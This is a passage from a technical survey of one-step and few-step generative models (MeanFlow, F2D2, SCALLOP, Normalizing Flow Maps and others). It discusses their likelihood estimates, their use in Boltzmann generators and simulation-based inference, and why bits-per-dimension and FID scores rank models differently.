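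*One-Step Generative Modeling via Training Dynamics Action* (Liang, Huang and Ling, 2026) introduces TDAC, the newest of these methods. All the samples share one set of network weights, so an update that moves one sample as W-Flow prescribes also shifts the others. TDAC selects movements that the network can fit closely with a small change in weights, while keeping a set fraction of the progress expected under the reference plan.

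| Model | Date | Calls | FID, ImageNet 256×256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanFlow | May 2025 | 1 | 3.43 |
| Improved MeanFlow | December 2025 | 1 | 1.72 |
| Drifting Model | February 2026 | 1 | 1.54 |
| W-Flow | May 2026 | 1 | 1.29 |
| CrossFlow | June 2026 | 1 | 1.62 |
| FiST | September 2026 | 2 | 1.15 |
| FiST | September 2026 | 3 | 1.11 |
| TDAC | October 2026 | 1 | 1.05 |

All of these samplers generate latent codes and need a separate decoder after the last network call, except *CrossFlow* (2026), which produces an image without one. Drifting Models, W-Flow and TDAC need no teacher, but they measure distances between samples in the features of a separate pretrained encoder.

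Scores in the lower half of this range are weak evidence of realism, since ImageNet's own validation images score 1.68. *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) uses a stricter comparison. It measures how far generated images lie from the training set in the features of 14 different encoders, then divides by the same distance for real validation images. A score of 1 means that generated images are as close to the training set as the validation images are. The best earlier generator scored about 2.05, and the paper's one-step model scored 1.30.

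### What few steps do to the likelihood

A flow-map network contains an ordinary velocity field, because u(x, t, t) approximates v(x, t). One can therefore integrate the field's divergence to get a log-likelihood. Ai and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 with a few Euler steps.

| Steps | Flow matching, BPD | FID | Shortcut model, BPD | FID | MeanFlow, BPD | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −9.93 | 20.63 | −12.07 | 7.10 | −9.00 | 4.34 |
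| 4 | −24.01 | 64.27 | −28.03 | 9.63 | −21.26 | 5.14 |
| 2 | −52.85 | 146.24 | −60.01 | 16.04 | −46.63 | 2.84 |
| 1 | −111.19 | 313.54 | −124.15 | 27.28 | −97.59 | 2.80 |

All of these scores are invalid because they are below zero. A score of −97.59 would give a typical test image a probability of about 2^300,000. Ranking by these scores would also put one-step flow matching, whose samples are useless, above MeanFlow.

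MeanFlow's sample quality does not improve its likelihood estimates because the two depend on different integrals along the same path. A sampling jump requires the average velocity, which MeanFlow learned, but the density requires the average divergence, which it did not learn, so the solver substitutes the divergence at a few points. With eight, four, two and one steps, MeanFlow's scores are 12, 24, 50 and 101 BPD below the flow-matching model's 1,024-step score of 3.12. The error roughly doubles when the step length doubles, as it does for plain flow matching.

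The direction of the jumps does not explain the poor scores. MeanFlow and the shortcut model train only on jumps towards the data, whereas scoring runs from the data to the noise. But Lagrangian self-distillation trains in both directions and still scored −69.83 in one step on CelebA-64, a set of face images, compared with 1.75 for a 1,024-step flow-matching model. Ai and colleagues' method, F2D2, gives the network a second output for the missing average.

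One could try to avoid the integral by treating the one-call sampler as a normalizing flow and using the Jacobian of x₀ + u(x₀, 0, 1) in the change-of-variables formula. This works in the Gaussian example because the map multiplies by 0.1, and the logarithm of 0.1 is the exact integral of the divergence. For a CIFAR-10 image, it would require 3,072 derivative passes, a full determinant and a search for the noise that produces the image.

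That search assumes there is only one such noise point. An exact flow map is invertible because paths never cross, but neither the architecture nor the loss forces a learned map to be invertible. If two noise points map to the same output, the output's density is the sum of their contributions, so a formula that counts only one gives too low a value. For example, applying f(x₀) = |x₀| to standard Gaussian noise gives a density of 0.704 at 0.5, but inverting only the positive branch gives 0.352.

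Integrating u(x, t, t) in a thousand steps gives a valid likelihood, but for the distribution that the slow solver would sample. In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, the same network had a KL divergence from the true distribution of 0.81 or 0.10, depending on the number of calls, so its fast and slow samplers draw from different distributions.

Drifting Models, W-Flow and TDAC learn only the map from noise to sample, so they have no velocity field to integrate. The noise may have fewer dimensions than the sample, in which case the outputs lie on a lower-dimensional surface and have no density in the full space. FiST starts with a teacher's paths, but its second phase evaluates only the final output, so the intermediate points can change. Scoring an input alongside any of these generators requires a separately trained density model.

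## Few-step models that also give a likelihood

A sampler that jumps from noise to data in a few steps can also give a likelihood. One method trains the network to predict the divergence accumulated along each jump, which avoids integrating it with a solver. Another restricts the network so that every jump is invertible and its Jacobian determinant is easy to compute, as in a normalizing flow. A predicted divergence can look plausible even when it is badly wrong. An invertible network gives the correct density for its own samples, but those samples are usually worse.

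### F2D2: a second output for the divergence

MeanFlow learns the average velocity u over a jump. Ai and colleagues also learn the average divergence over the same jump, with the sign reversed:

D(x, t, s) = −1/(s − t) · ∫ div v(x_τ, τ) dτ, from t to s.

Their method is F2D2, short for fast flow joint distillation. The divergence depends only on the time and the position of the moving point, so D needs the same inputs as u, and one network can supply both. On CIFAR-10 the addition is a small head that turns the network's last features into a single number. Scoring a point x in one step takes one jump from the data end to the noise end:

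log p(x) = log p₀(x − u(x, 1, 0)) + D(x, 1, 0).

In the Gaussian example, the point 0.1 lands on 1 and D is 2.303, which gives the exact log-density, 0.884. With more steps, the model makes several shorter jumps and adds up their contributions. Scoring in 8 steps takes 8 forward passes, compared with 1,024 forward and 1,024 backward passes for the reference solution.

The shortcut version of F2D2 keeps the shortcut model's two losses for u and adds two for D:

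1. For a jump of zero length, D should match minus the divergence of the velocity network, which one random probe estimates.
2. For a longer jump, D should match the average of its values over the two half-jumps, where the second half-jump starts at the point that the first one reaches.

The MeanFlow version applies the MeanFlow identity to D as well, with minus the divergence in place of the velocity.

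The divergence target is very noisy. Ai and colleagues give a variance of about 1.8 million for the probe estimate, or a standard deviation of about 1,340 nats. A CIFAR-10 picture at 3.12 BPD has a total divergence of about −12,600 nats over the whole path. Regression averages the noise out, but the numbers are too large for a network to fit easily, so the training code multiplies them by 0.00005. The results are sensitive to this factor. A factor ten times smaller gave a BPD between 5.38 and 5.60 at every step count and worse samples, while one ten times larger gave a one-step BPD of −2.92.

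The accuracy of the divergence target depends on the velocity network, so training goes in stages, starting with an ordinary flow-matching model (the teacher), then a few-step sampler, and finally the divergence head. On CIFAR-10 the first two stages took about a day each on eight GPUs, and the last took 5 hours. The last stage needs careful early stopping because further training can make the likelihood worse, so Ai and colleagues end it when the BPD reaches a calibrated value. A close match between the model's average BPD and the teacher's is therefore partly due to the stopping rule.

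### Running a forward-only model backwards

Scoring runs from data to noise, but the shortcut and MeanFlow models have only learned jumps towards the data. To avoid retraining them, Ai and colleagues take the learned jump of the same length from the same point and reverse the sign of its changes in position and log-density.

This works for short jumps because the velocity just after time t is nearly the same as just before it, but it can fail for long jumps. In the Gaussian example, the divergence adds up to −0.688 between t = 0 and t = 0.5, and to −1.614 between t = 0.5 and t = 1. Using the forward jump for a backward jump from 0.5 to 0 would give −1.614 instead of −0.688, an error of 0.93 nats or 1.3 bits per coordinate. The first backward jump also starts at t = 1, so the forward jump used for it would end after t = 1, where the network has no training examples. Ai and colleagues report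 that the networks generalize to such inputs in practice.

### What the CIFAR-10 numbers show

The table gives results for three versions of F2D2. Shortcut-Distill is a shortcut model that takes its velocity targets from the teacher instead of from random pairs. The teacher scores 3.12 BPD with 1,024 steps, so the best value is the one closest to 3.12, not the lowest. "Error per image" is the average absolute difference between the model's BPD and the teacher's for the same image.

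| Model | Measure | 8 steps | 4 steps | 2 steps | 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut-F2D2 | average BPD | 3.07 | 3.26 | 2.73 | 0.20 |
| | error per image | 0.52 | 0.55 | 1.01 | 3.08 |
| | FID | 8.78 | 10.21 | 15.58 | 27.35 |
| Shortcut-Distill-F2D2 | average BPD | 3.12 | 2.87 | 2.38 | 1.62 |
| | error per image | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.69 |
| | FID | 5.68 | 5.96 | 7.35 | 13.76 |
| MeanFlow-F2D2 | average BPD | 2.38 | 1.34 | 1.63 | 3.51 |
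| | error per image | 0.80 | 1.78 | 1.51 | 0.60 |
| | FID | 3.78 | 4.37 | 2.59 | 3.02 |

This is a very large improvement over plain flow matching, which scores −9.93 at 8 steps and −111.19 at 1 step. The remaining errors are still large. The two-step average of Shortcut-Distill-F2D2 is 0.74 BPD too low, or about 1,576 nats per image. Its one-step score of 1.62 would beat the 2.50 that Shen and colleagues report for CIFAR-10, even though the model is distilled from one that scores 3.12. Training does not force these estimated densities to integrate to one, so a low BPD is not evidence of a good model.

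Errors on individual images also cancel out in the averages. With 8 steps, Shortcut-Distill-F2D2 matches the teacher's average to two decimals, but it is off by 0.41 BPD, or about 870 nats, on a typical image. MeanFlow-F2D2's average BPD does not steadily approach the teacher's as the number of steps grows. It is closest with one step and furthest with four. Comparing results at N, 2N and 4N steps, the standard test for a numerical solver, therefore gives little evidence of whether an F2D2 score is right.

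Ai and colleagues take the errors per image as evidence that the scores are accurate enough for individual samples. For an alarm, the order of the scores matters more than their size, and the errors per image don't show whether the order is preserved. The paper reports neither a rank correlation with the teacher nor a test on unfamiliar inputs. MeanFlow-F2D2 with 4 steps has an average error per image of 1.78, exactly the difference between its average BPD of 1.34 and the reference value of 3.12, so practically every image gets too low a BPD. A uniform shift would preserve the ranking, but a shift that varied by half a bit between images would reorder many of them. Anyone who wants to use the fast score for an alarm should score a few hundred normal and abnormal inputs with both the teacher and the fast model, and compare the two rankings.

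A version that learns jumps in both directions does not need to reverse the forward jumps. On CelebA-64 face images, it scored between 1.64 and 1.75 BPD at all four step counts, against 1.75 for its flow-matching reference. The error per image was 0.18 BPD with 8 steps and 0.53 with one. Each image has 12,288 coordinates, so even the 8-step error is still about 1,500 nats. On a two-dimensional checkerboard with a known density, this version recovered the right pattern and values with a single network call.

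Ai and colleagues also use the divergence output in sampling. They draw a noise point, compute its predicted one-step likelihood, and move the point one gradient step to increase that likelihood before generating the image. With this change, a two-step MeanFlow model had a lower FID than a 1,024-step flow-matching model of the same size. However, the adjusted noise is no longer Gaussian, so the formula for log p(x) does not give the density of these samples.

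### Training the divergence without random probes

OuYang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Step Boltzmann Generators via Scalable Likelihood Flow Maps*, replace the noisy divergence target. Their model, SCALLOP, is otherwise a version of F2D2. The log-density at a moving point changes for two reasons: the point moves to places with a different density, and the density at each place changes over time. The chain rule gives

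d log p_t(x_t)/dt = v · ∇ log p_t(x_t) + ∂ log p_t(x_t)/∂t.

Nobody knows p_t for real data. For a fixed data point x₁, however, x_t is Gaussian with mean t·x₁ and standard deviation 1 − t, so both terms have simple formulas. As in flow matching, regressing on these formulas for random pairs gives the same gradient as regressing on the unknown quantity. The target for D at a jump of zero length becomes

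[d − x₀ · (v(x_t, t) − (x₁ − x₀))] / (1 − t),

where d is the number of coordinates and v comes from a trained flow-matching model. Computing it takes no derivative of any network.

The formula holds in the Gaussian example. At t = 0.5 and x = 1, the velocity is −1.96. The pair x₀ = 2, x₁ = 0 gives a target of 1.84, and the pair x₀ = 1.9, x₁ = 0.1 gives 2.61. The average target over all pairs through that point is 1.96, the negative of the divergence there.

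OuYang and colleagues report that this target reduces training variance by a factor of up to 100, and that SCALLOP trains faster than F2D2 and gives more accurate likelihoods on images. The architecture still does not tie the predicted divergence to the sampling map, so the model's estimated density may not match the distribution of its samples.

### Normalizing Flow Maps: every jump is a flow

TarFlow's likelihood applies to a noisy image, because the denoising step that follows has no computable determinant. The Normalizing Flow Maps (NFM) of Ruscio and colleagues, released in October 2026, are meant to give a density for the clean image. An NFM is a family of maps, one for each pair of noise levels s and t, where level 1 is pure noise and level 0 is clean data. Each map takes a sample from level s to the lower level t and has an exact inverse. The change-of-variables formula then gives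 the density at t from the density at s. A family that contains only the map from 1 to 0 is an ordinary normalizing flow.

The networks are improved TarFlows that take the noise levels as extra inputs. Ruscio and colleagues train them in two ways.

**NFM-D** trains by matching distributions. Each training step mixes a clean image with a little noise at a random level t, runs the flow from level t to level 1, and applies the usual flow loss. On 64×64 ImageNet, t is at most 0.15. This resembles TarFlow's training, except that the noise level varies and the network receives it as an input. Setting t to 0 at sampling time produces a clean image in a single jump, with no denoising step.

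Varying the noise also prevents the collapse onto thin spikes that maximum likelihood allows on a finite training set. Ruscio and colleagues prove that the NFM-D loss is bounded below, because spikes fit noisy pictures poorly. However, the clean density is extrapolated from slightly noisy data. Their proof that the error at t = 0 stays small assumes that the KL divergence between data and model changes smoothly as the noise vanishes. Atom positions can meet this condition, but raw integer pixels cannot, because their distribution turns into spikes as t approaches 0 and its divergence from any smooth model grows without limit. A pixel likelihood therefore still requires dequantization.

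**Matching points (NFM-R).** This variant uses a MeanFlow-style regression loss. The flow δ predicts the clean picture, and the jump from s to t mixes that prediction with the input:

f(x) = (t/s) · x + ((s − t)/s) · δ(x).

For t = 0, the first term disappears and the jump is the flow itself, whose triangular Jacobians have simple determinants. For any other t, the Jacobian of the sum has no simple determinant, so only one-step samples have a computable density. On images, NFM-R also learns from pairs of noise and pictures generated by an existing diffusion model, and its loss includes a perceptual term.

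NFM-R is invertible in exact arithmetic, but rounding errors can become so large that the inverse no longer returns the original point. Ruscio and colleagues restored invertibility on CIFAR-10 by adding strong noise to the data, reducing it to zero over the first 300 epochs of training, and using 64-bit arithmetic for inference. Their other recipe omits the noise, requires less computation and gives better samples, but the resulting model is not numerically invertible.

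| Model, ImageNet 64×64 | Parameters | FID | Density of the finished picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved TarFlow with cleaning step | 122 million | 4.89 | no |
| NFM-D, one step | 123 million | 4.59 | yes |
| NFM-R, one step | 127 million | 3.60 | not reliable, because inversion fails numerically |
| EDM, a diffusion model | 296 million | 1.36 | only by integrating the ODE |

NFM-D gives clean-data likelihoods and a slightly better FID than the flow it builds on, but a larger diffusion model has a much better one. The image tables contain no BPD, so it is unclear how NFM compares as a density estimator with TarFlow (2.99 BPD) or a flow-matching model (3.31 BPD).

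The density is useful in reinforcement learning. REINFORCE, a standard method, raises the log-density of outputs that earn a high reward, and a penalty on the KL divergence keeps the model close to its starting point. Both need the log-density of the finished sample. Ruscio and colleagues fine-tuned CIFAR-10 models this way with a reward for green frogs. Five updates clearly changed NFM-D's output but changed NFM-R's only slightly. For the non-invertible NFM-R on ImageNet, they had to differentiate the reward instead.

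### Normalizing Trajectory Models: a flow for every denoising step

A diffusion sampler treats each denoising step as a Gaussian. This is accurate for tiny steps, but in a long step many different clean pictures could have produced the same noisy one, so the correct distribution of the result has several peaks. *Normalizing Trajectory Models* replaces the Gaussian with a conditional normalizing flow. Two shallow TarFlow blocks map the pictures at both noise levels to another space of the same size. In that space, a deep Transformer predicts a Gaussian distribution for the less noisy picture given the noisier one. Training maximizes the exact log-likelihood of each step.

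On 256×256 ImageNet, the model reached an FID of 2.80 with 16 steps and 3.83 with 4. STARFlow reached 2.67 with the same latent codes, but it needs 256 sequential steps. Images generated in a single step are badly degraded, because the shallow blocks must then model everything that the Gaussian cannot.

The model gives an exact likelihood only for the whole chain of noisy versions, from pure noise down to the cleanest level. Computing the density of the last element alone would require integrating over all the others, the same problem that leads to the variational bound in diffusion models. The last element is also still a slightly noisy latent code, which must go through a cleaning step or a learned denoiser and then a decoder to become a picture. For scoring an input picture, this model is therefore closer to a diffusion model with a better bound than to a normalizing flow.

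### Boltzmann generators, where density errors show up

In some uses a wrong density quickly gives a wrong answer. A molecule at temperature T takes the shape x with probability proportional to exp(−E(x)/kT), where E is the energy and k is Boltzmann's constant. Simulating the molecule's motion can take very long, because it rarely crosses from one stable shape to another. A Boltzmann generator instead draws independent shapes from a trained model with density q and corrects them with importance weights:

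w(x) = exp(−E(x)/kT) ÷ q(x).

Shapes that the model draws too often get a low weight, and shapes that it draws too rarely get a high one. The average of any property is its weighted sum over the samples divided by the sum of the weights. The division cancels the unknown constant in the target distribution and any constant error in log q, but not errors that differ between samples.

The effective sample size measures how much is left after weighting:

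ESS = (sum of w)² ÷ (sum of w²).

Four equal weights give an effective sample size (ESS) of 4, while weights of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give 1.64. If the model is perfect but its log-density has a random Gaussian error with standard deviation e for each sample, the expected share of useful samples is exp(−e²). With 10,000 samples, a standard deviation of 1 nat leaves about 3,700 useful samples, 2 nats leaves about 180, and 3 nats leaves about one. Likelihoods that are off by hundreds of nats per image, as F2D2's are on CIFAR-10, would be useless for reweighting. Molecules have far fewer coordinates than images, so the errors can be much smaller.

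ESS can be high even when the model misses a stable shape completely, because the samples it does draw can all have similar weights. Reweighting also gives the wrong distribution if q is not the density of the sampler that produced the samples. This is a risk for F2D2 and SCALLOP, which draw samples with a fast map but estimate the density that a slow solver would give.

FALCON (few-step accurate likelihoods for continuous flows) avoids the mismatch by computing the determinant of the fast map itself. It uses an unrestricted network for the flow map and adds a penalty to the training loss to encourage invertibility. The determinant takes about a million operations for 100 coordinates, but this number grows with the cube of the dimension, which rules out images. OuYang and colleagues report that SCALLOP is 100 times faster than FALCON at inference with comparable results, and 10 times faster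 than normalizing flows with better results.

Ruscio and colleagues report less favourable results for SCALLOP. They measured how far the samples lie from long molecular simulations in their distributions of energies and backbone angles. The table shows these distances for two small peptides, made of three and six alanine units; lower is better. SBG is a TarFlow-type flow trained by maximum likelihood.

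| Model | Source of the density | Energy, 3 units | Energy, 6 units | Angles, 3 units | Angles, 6 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F2D2 | predicted divergence | 2.16 | 10.14 | 0.219 | 1.143 |
| SCALLOP | predicted divergence | 1.60 | 5.85 | 0.212 | 1.120 |
| FALCON | full determinant | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.452 | 1.256 |
| SBG | triangular determinant | 0.60 | 1.19 | 0.503 | 1.444 |

The models with a predicted divergence score best on angles and worst on energies. Angles describe the overall shape, which a good sampler gets right without reweighting. Energies are very sensitive to tiny errors in the distances between atoms, and removing samples with such errors requires accurate weights. This suggests that F2D2 and SCALLOP are good samplers whose densities are too inaccurate for reweighting, although differences in training could also contribute.

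The two NFM variants allow a cleaner comparison because they share an architecture. On the three-unit peptide, the raw samples of both had an energy distance above one billion, because a few overlapping atoms are enough to produce an enormous energy. After resampling with the weights, the distance was 0.15 for NFM-D and 0.54 for NFM-R. Ruscio and colleagues attribute the difference to NFM-D's better likelihoods.

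NFM-D also did well on chignolin, a small protein of ten residues. Its energy distance was 5.1 with importance weights and 3.4 with sequential Monte Carlo, which moves the samples to the target distribution in stages. A flow with the same architecture trained by maximum likelihood had a distance of 10.9 with sequential Monte Carlo, but the uncertainty was nearly as large as the value. On unseen peptides of eight residues, the distance fell from 11.3 for an earlier TarFlow to 8.6 with the improved architecture and training settings, and to 7.4 with the NFM-D loss, so the new loss accounts for less than a third of the improvement. Ruscio and colleagues follow earlier work in not reporting the effective sample size, so readers cannot tell how many samples the results effectively depend on.

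### Simulation-based inference: a likelihood that a program calls thousands of times

Many scientific models can simulate random data y from parameters θ, but nobody can write down the probability of y given θ. Neural likelihood estimation trains a density model q(y | θ) on simulated pairs (θ, y). A Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) sampler then uses q to sample parameters that fit the real data, which takes thousands of likelihood evaluations for each dataset. If q is a flow-matching model, each evaluation requires solving an ODE.

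*Conditional Mean Flows* (Arruda, Hasenauer and Radev, 2026) trains a MeanFlow model that takes the simulation parameters θ as an extra input. To compute the likelihood of an observation, the method jumps from the data to the noise in one or a few steps and calculates the exact Jacobian determinant of each jump. This is feasible because these problems have few coordinates. As in FALCON, the loss penalizes the distance between a point and where it lands after a jump and the return jump. Some of these round trips use the parameters of a different simulation, because an MCMC sampler also tries parameters that do not fit the observation.

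On a model from cognitive science, one-step scoring matched the error of 200-step flow matching and made the MCMC run about 200 times faster. In a two-dimensional test with a known answer, a few steps gave good samples, but the densities kept improving with more steps. The penalty encourages invertibility but does not guarantee it, so an accurate result on one problem does not show that the densities will be valid on another.

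Arruda and colleagues also show how to use a fast density without having to trust it. The same network has an output for the ordinary velocity, so it contains both a fast likelihood and a slow one that an accurate ODE solver computes. In delayed-acceptance MCMC, a short chain of cheap steps uses the fast likelihood to propose new parameters θ′. The program then computes the slow likelihood once and accepts θ′ with probability

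min{1, [π_slow(θ′) · π_fast(θ)] ÷ [π_slow(θ) · π_fast(θ′)]},

where π_slow and π_fast are the posterior densities under the two likelihoods. In the long run the chain samples the slow model's posterior, whatever the errors of the fast one. A poor fast likelihood leads to more rejections, and so to a longer run, but it does not bias the answer.

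## Why better likelihood and better samples come apart

Esfandiari and colleagues compiled CIFAR-10 scores for about two dozen models, and BPD and FID often rank them differently. DenseFlow, a normalizing flow from 2021, has a better BPD than EDM, a 2022 diffusion model built for image quality (2.98 against 3.21). But EDM has a much better FID (2.02 against 34.90). A short calculation shows that such reversals are possible in principle, and experiments on diffusion models show how they arise in practice.

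### The argument from mixtures

Suppose that p is an excellent density model of images and that q produces only white noise. Build a third model that draws from p one time in a hundred and from q the rest of the time. Its density is 0.01p + 0.99q, which is never below 0.01p, so

log(0.01p(x) + 0.99q(x)) ≥ log p(x) − log 100.

Suppose a mixture draws 1% of its samples from a good model p and 99% from a noise model q. Its log-likelihood on any image is at most 4.61 nats below p's, however bad q is. Spread over the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, that is 0.002 BPD, which usually disappears when people round scores to two decimals. Theis and colleagues, who take the argument from earlier work by van den Oord and Dambre, compare this loss with the thousands of nats that can separate two CIFAR-10 models. If only one sample in a million came from p, the loss would still be at most 13.8 nats,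 or 0.0065 BPD.

A model with excellent samples and poor likelihood is just as easy to build. One example is a lookup table that returns stored training images with a little Gaussian noise added. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one brightness level, and a test image differs from its nearest stored image by 20 levels per coordinate (root mean square). The table then scores about 290 BPD on that image, while a model that treats all 256 values as equally likely scores 8. Raising the noise to 20 levels would lower the table's score to about 6.4, but the samples would look noisy.

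If the lookup table replaces the white noise, the model produces realistic pictures at least 99% of the time, and its log-likelihood is at most 4.61 nats below that of p. Good samples are therefore no evidence of a good density. The usual check for memorization, which shows each sample next to the nearest training image, is also weak. Theis and colleagues found that shifting a picture by two pixels could change which training image was nearest.

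The noisy mixture is useless as a generator but works well for other tasks. When it fills in the missing part of a photograph x, the weight on p's answer is

σ(log p(x) − log q(x) − log 99),

where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. If p scores 3 BPD on the photograph and q scores 8, the difference is about 10,600 nats, and the weight on p is 1 for all practical purposes. The mixture also compresses images almost as well as p does.

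A Parzen window estimate, which approximates a model's likelihood from its samples alone, can rank a crude model above the true distribution. The method places a small Gaussian around each of, typically, 10,000 samples and scores test images under the resulting density. On MNIST digits, it gave samples from the true distribution 243 nats and a simple model based on k-means clustering 313 (higher is better).

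### Fine detail and global structure

A diffusion model can improve in likelihood without producing better images, because likelihood and image quality depend on different noise levels.

The likelihood bound weights errors in the noise estimate equally at every log-SNR. Their effect on the picture varies widely with log-SNR, because an error in the noise estimate is multiplied by σ/α in the estimate of the clean image. Suppose a network's squared error is 0.01 per coordinate above the minimum over a range of 4.4 units of log-SNR. The bound then worsens by ½ × 4.4 × 0.01 = 0.022 nats per coordinate, or about 68 nats for a CIFAR-10 picture, wherever the range lies.

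- If the stretch runs from 13.3 down to 8.9, where the picture is almost clean, the estimated picture is off by 0.02 to 0.15 of a brightness level. Nobody can see that.
- If it runs from 2.2 down to −2.2, the estimate is off by 4 to 38 levels, which can change the shapes in the picture.

At high noise the sampler determines the layout and the objects, and once the noise has fallen to a few brightness levels, only fine texture remains to be determined. Earlier work cited by Esfandiari and colleagues found that accurate scores at high noise are crucial for realistic samples, and that likelihood is very sensitive to low-level pixel statistics. Training on images with 5 bits per colour value instead of 8, which removes the finest brightness differences, can make samples look better.

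Most image models train with loss weights that favour higher noise levels, and a network of limited size will be better at the levels the loss emphasizes.

### Merging two experts

Esfandiari and colleagues tested this explanation in November 2025 by combining two trained networks into one sampler. EDM handles the high noise levels, and a retrained VDM, which has the better likelihood, handles the low ones. Both networks estimate the score of noisy data, so the sampler only has to match their log-SNRs and switch from one to the other at a chosen point. Neither network needs further training.

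The table below shows the amount of noise, in brightness levels, at which VDM takes over, converted from the fraction of the noise schedule given in the original results. BPD comes from integrating the probability-flow ODE, with truncated-normal noise added to the pixels, and FID uses samples from the same ODE.

| VDM takes over at a noise of | CIFAR-10 BPD | CIFAR-10 FID | ImageNet 32×32 BPD | ImageNet 32×32 FID |
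|---|---|---|---|---|
| never (EDM alone) | 3.21 | 2.02 | 4.04 | 7.38 |
| 0.5 levels | 2.83 | 2.05 | 3.80 | 7.44 |
| 1.5 levels | 2.69 | 2.03 | 3.76 | 7.39 |
| 4.5 levels | 2.63 | 2.01 | 3.74 | 7.26 |
| 14 levels | 2.62 | 2.14 | 3.72 | 6.98 |
| 41 levels | 2.62 | 2.82 | 3.72 | 6.58 |
| 124 levels | 2.63 | 4.75 | 3.72 | 6.72 |
| from the start (VDM alone) | 2.64 | 9.37 | 3.72 | 9.85 |

On CIFAR-10, nearly all of the likelihood gain comes from barely visible noise. Using VDM only for noise below 1.5 brightness levels, and EDM for the rest, improves the BPD by 0.52, or about 1,100 nats per image, and barely changes the FID. Of that gain, 0.12 comes from a narrow range of the lowest noise levels that EDM's training did not cover. The FID gets worse once VDM also handles noise of 41 brightness levels or more, but by then the BPD has stopped improving.

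The merged sampler is a single ODE, so its BPD and FID describe the same distribution. A good BPD and a good FID are therefore compatible, and EDM's poor likelihood comes from the noise levels that its training neglected. The experiment does not show that one network can learn to give both good likelihood and good samples without a trade-off, because the merged model uses two networks.

It also doesn't show that merging gives a better model than the best expert on each measure. On CIFAR-10 the margins are 0.02 BPD and 0.01 FID, and the FID difference is too small to mean anything. The larger FID gain on ImageNet 32×32 may come more from the EDM used there, which Esfandiari and colleagues trained themselves without tuning, than from merging. Their own list includes a one-step model with an FID of 0.79 on 32×32 ImageNet. The best switching point also differs between the two datasets and has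 to be found by trial.

### When the two measures move together

A change that improves the model at every noise level can improve both likelihood and sample quality. In the same list, data augmentation improved one diffusion ODE's BPD from 2.57 to 2.42 and its FID from 10.74 to 3.76. In experiments by Lipman and colleagues, flow matching on straight paths beat noise prediction on both measures.

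Zhai and colleagues found that TarFlow's training loss and FID fell together during training and were also correlated across models with different numbers of blocks and layers. The mechanism above suggests this happened because the models trained on images with Gaussian noise several brightness levels strong. That noise hides the finest detail, so likelihood depends mostly on structure that people notice and that affects FID. The result does not carry over to BPD on nearly clean pixels.

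A lower denoising error does not guarantee a lower FID either. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) found that averaging several diffusion models in an ensemble improved the score-matching loss but did not consistently improve image-quality metrics. In its experiments with noise added to the score itself, the change in the loss did not reliably predict the change in FID.

FID is only a rough measure of visible quality, so a disagreement between BPD and FID does not always mean that BPD disagrees with what people see. The model in *Image Generation with a Sphere Encoder* (2026) reached an FID of 0.94 on CIFAR-10 after 10,000 epochs, without a proportional gain in visual clarity. On ImageNet, using more than four sampling steps improved its FID to 3.9 and sharpened local edges, but could make objects more abstract.

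### The most probable pictures are cartoons and blurs

If likelihood tracked image quality, the pictures with the highest density should look especially good. Karczewski and colleagues went looking for them.

They first needed the density of pictures from the random diffusion sampler, since the usual ODE formula covers only the deterministic one. During a short random step, the log-density at the moving point changes for three reasons. The point moves up or down the slope of the log-density, the density at each place changes with time, and random movement across a curved surface shifts the average height. The change with time contains half of g² times the divergence of the score. The curvature term contains the same quantity with the opposite sign, so the two cancel. For a drift f(t)·x, this leaves

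d log p = −(f·d + ½g²‖s‖²) dt + g s·dW,

where s is the score, d the number of coordinates and dW the random kick that the sampler has just drawn. Time runs towards the data, so dt is negative.

We can check the formula for one coordinate with f = 0 and g = 1, when the noisy data are Gaussian with variance t. The average of s² is then 1/t, so by the formula the average log-density should rise at the rate 1/(2t) as t falls. The average log-density of such a Gaussian is a constant minus ½ log t, which does rise at that rate.

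Tracking the density takes no extra network calls because the sampler already computes everything in the formula. With a learned score, the tracked value is too high on average and the variational bound is too low, so the average error of each is at most the average difference between them. On 512 samples from each of two CIFAR-10 models, the tracked value's correlation with the ODE log-likelihood was 0.999 for the model trained for sample quality and 0.996 for the other. Ordinary diffusion processes can't remove the error completely, because a linear drift turns non-Gaussian data into an exact Gaussian only in infinite time.

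To find high-density pictures, Karczewski and colleagues run the normal sampler down to some noise level, then continue with the same drift but no added noise. For Gaussian data, this gives the most probable clean point given the noisy one. For images it is only an approximation, but on CIFAR-10 its result had a higher likelihood than all 512 ordinary completions of the same noisy picture, at every noise level they tried.

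On models of faces, churches and ImageNet photographs, the results depended on where the random kicks stopped:

- at high noise, the pictures were blank;
- at moderate noise, they looked like cartoon drawings;
- at low noise, they were blurred photographs.

The training data contained no cartoons. Each picture lacks the variation that the omitted random noise would have added. Stopping the noise late in sampling removes only the texture, but stopping it early removes the objects too, which fits what different noise levels contribute to a picture.

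Two further tests used FFHQ-256, a set of face photographs. Blurring a test photograph always raised its likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more. Pictures containing less information, as measured by PNG file size, also tended to have higher log-likelihoods, with a correlation of 97%. That figure comes from 1,344 pictures, 192 at each of seven blur strengths from none to extreme. Such a wide range of blur inflates the correlation, which could be much lower for unblurred photographs alone.

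A log-likelihood is a negative code length, so smooth images, whose pixels are easy to predict from one another, get high likelihoods. The model still almost never samples them, because they occupy a tiny volume. Similarly, a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at zero, where the log-density is about 1,536 nats above that of a typical sample, yet its samples lie about 55 units from zero.

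A good sampler has to avoid the highest-density regions as well as the low-density ones, so the popular explanation that guidance works by keeping samplers out of low-density regions is incomplete. The likelihood guidance of Ai and colleagues improved the FID of a two-step model, probably because it takes only one small gradient step.

### The families side by side

The table compares the families on CIFAR-10 because both BPD and FID are available there for most of them. Each row describes one model, since combining one model's BPD with another's FID would not show whether a family can do well on both at once. The VDM, EDM and merged rows come from the evaluation by Esfandiari and colleagues, the two flow rows with an FID from Ruscio and colleagues, the Jet row from Kolesnikov and colleagues, and the flow-matching and F2D2 rows from Ai and colleagues. CTM, the consistency trajectory model,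 learns jumps along a diffusion path, and SiD condenses a trained diffusion model into a one-step generator.

| Model, year | Training | Calls per sample | Calls per likelihood | Kind of likelihood | BPD | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
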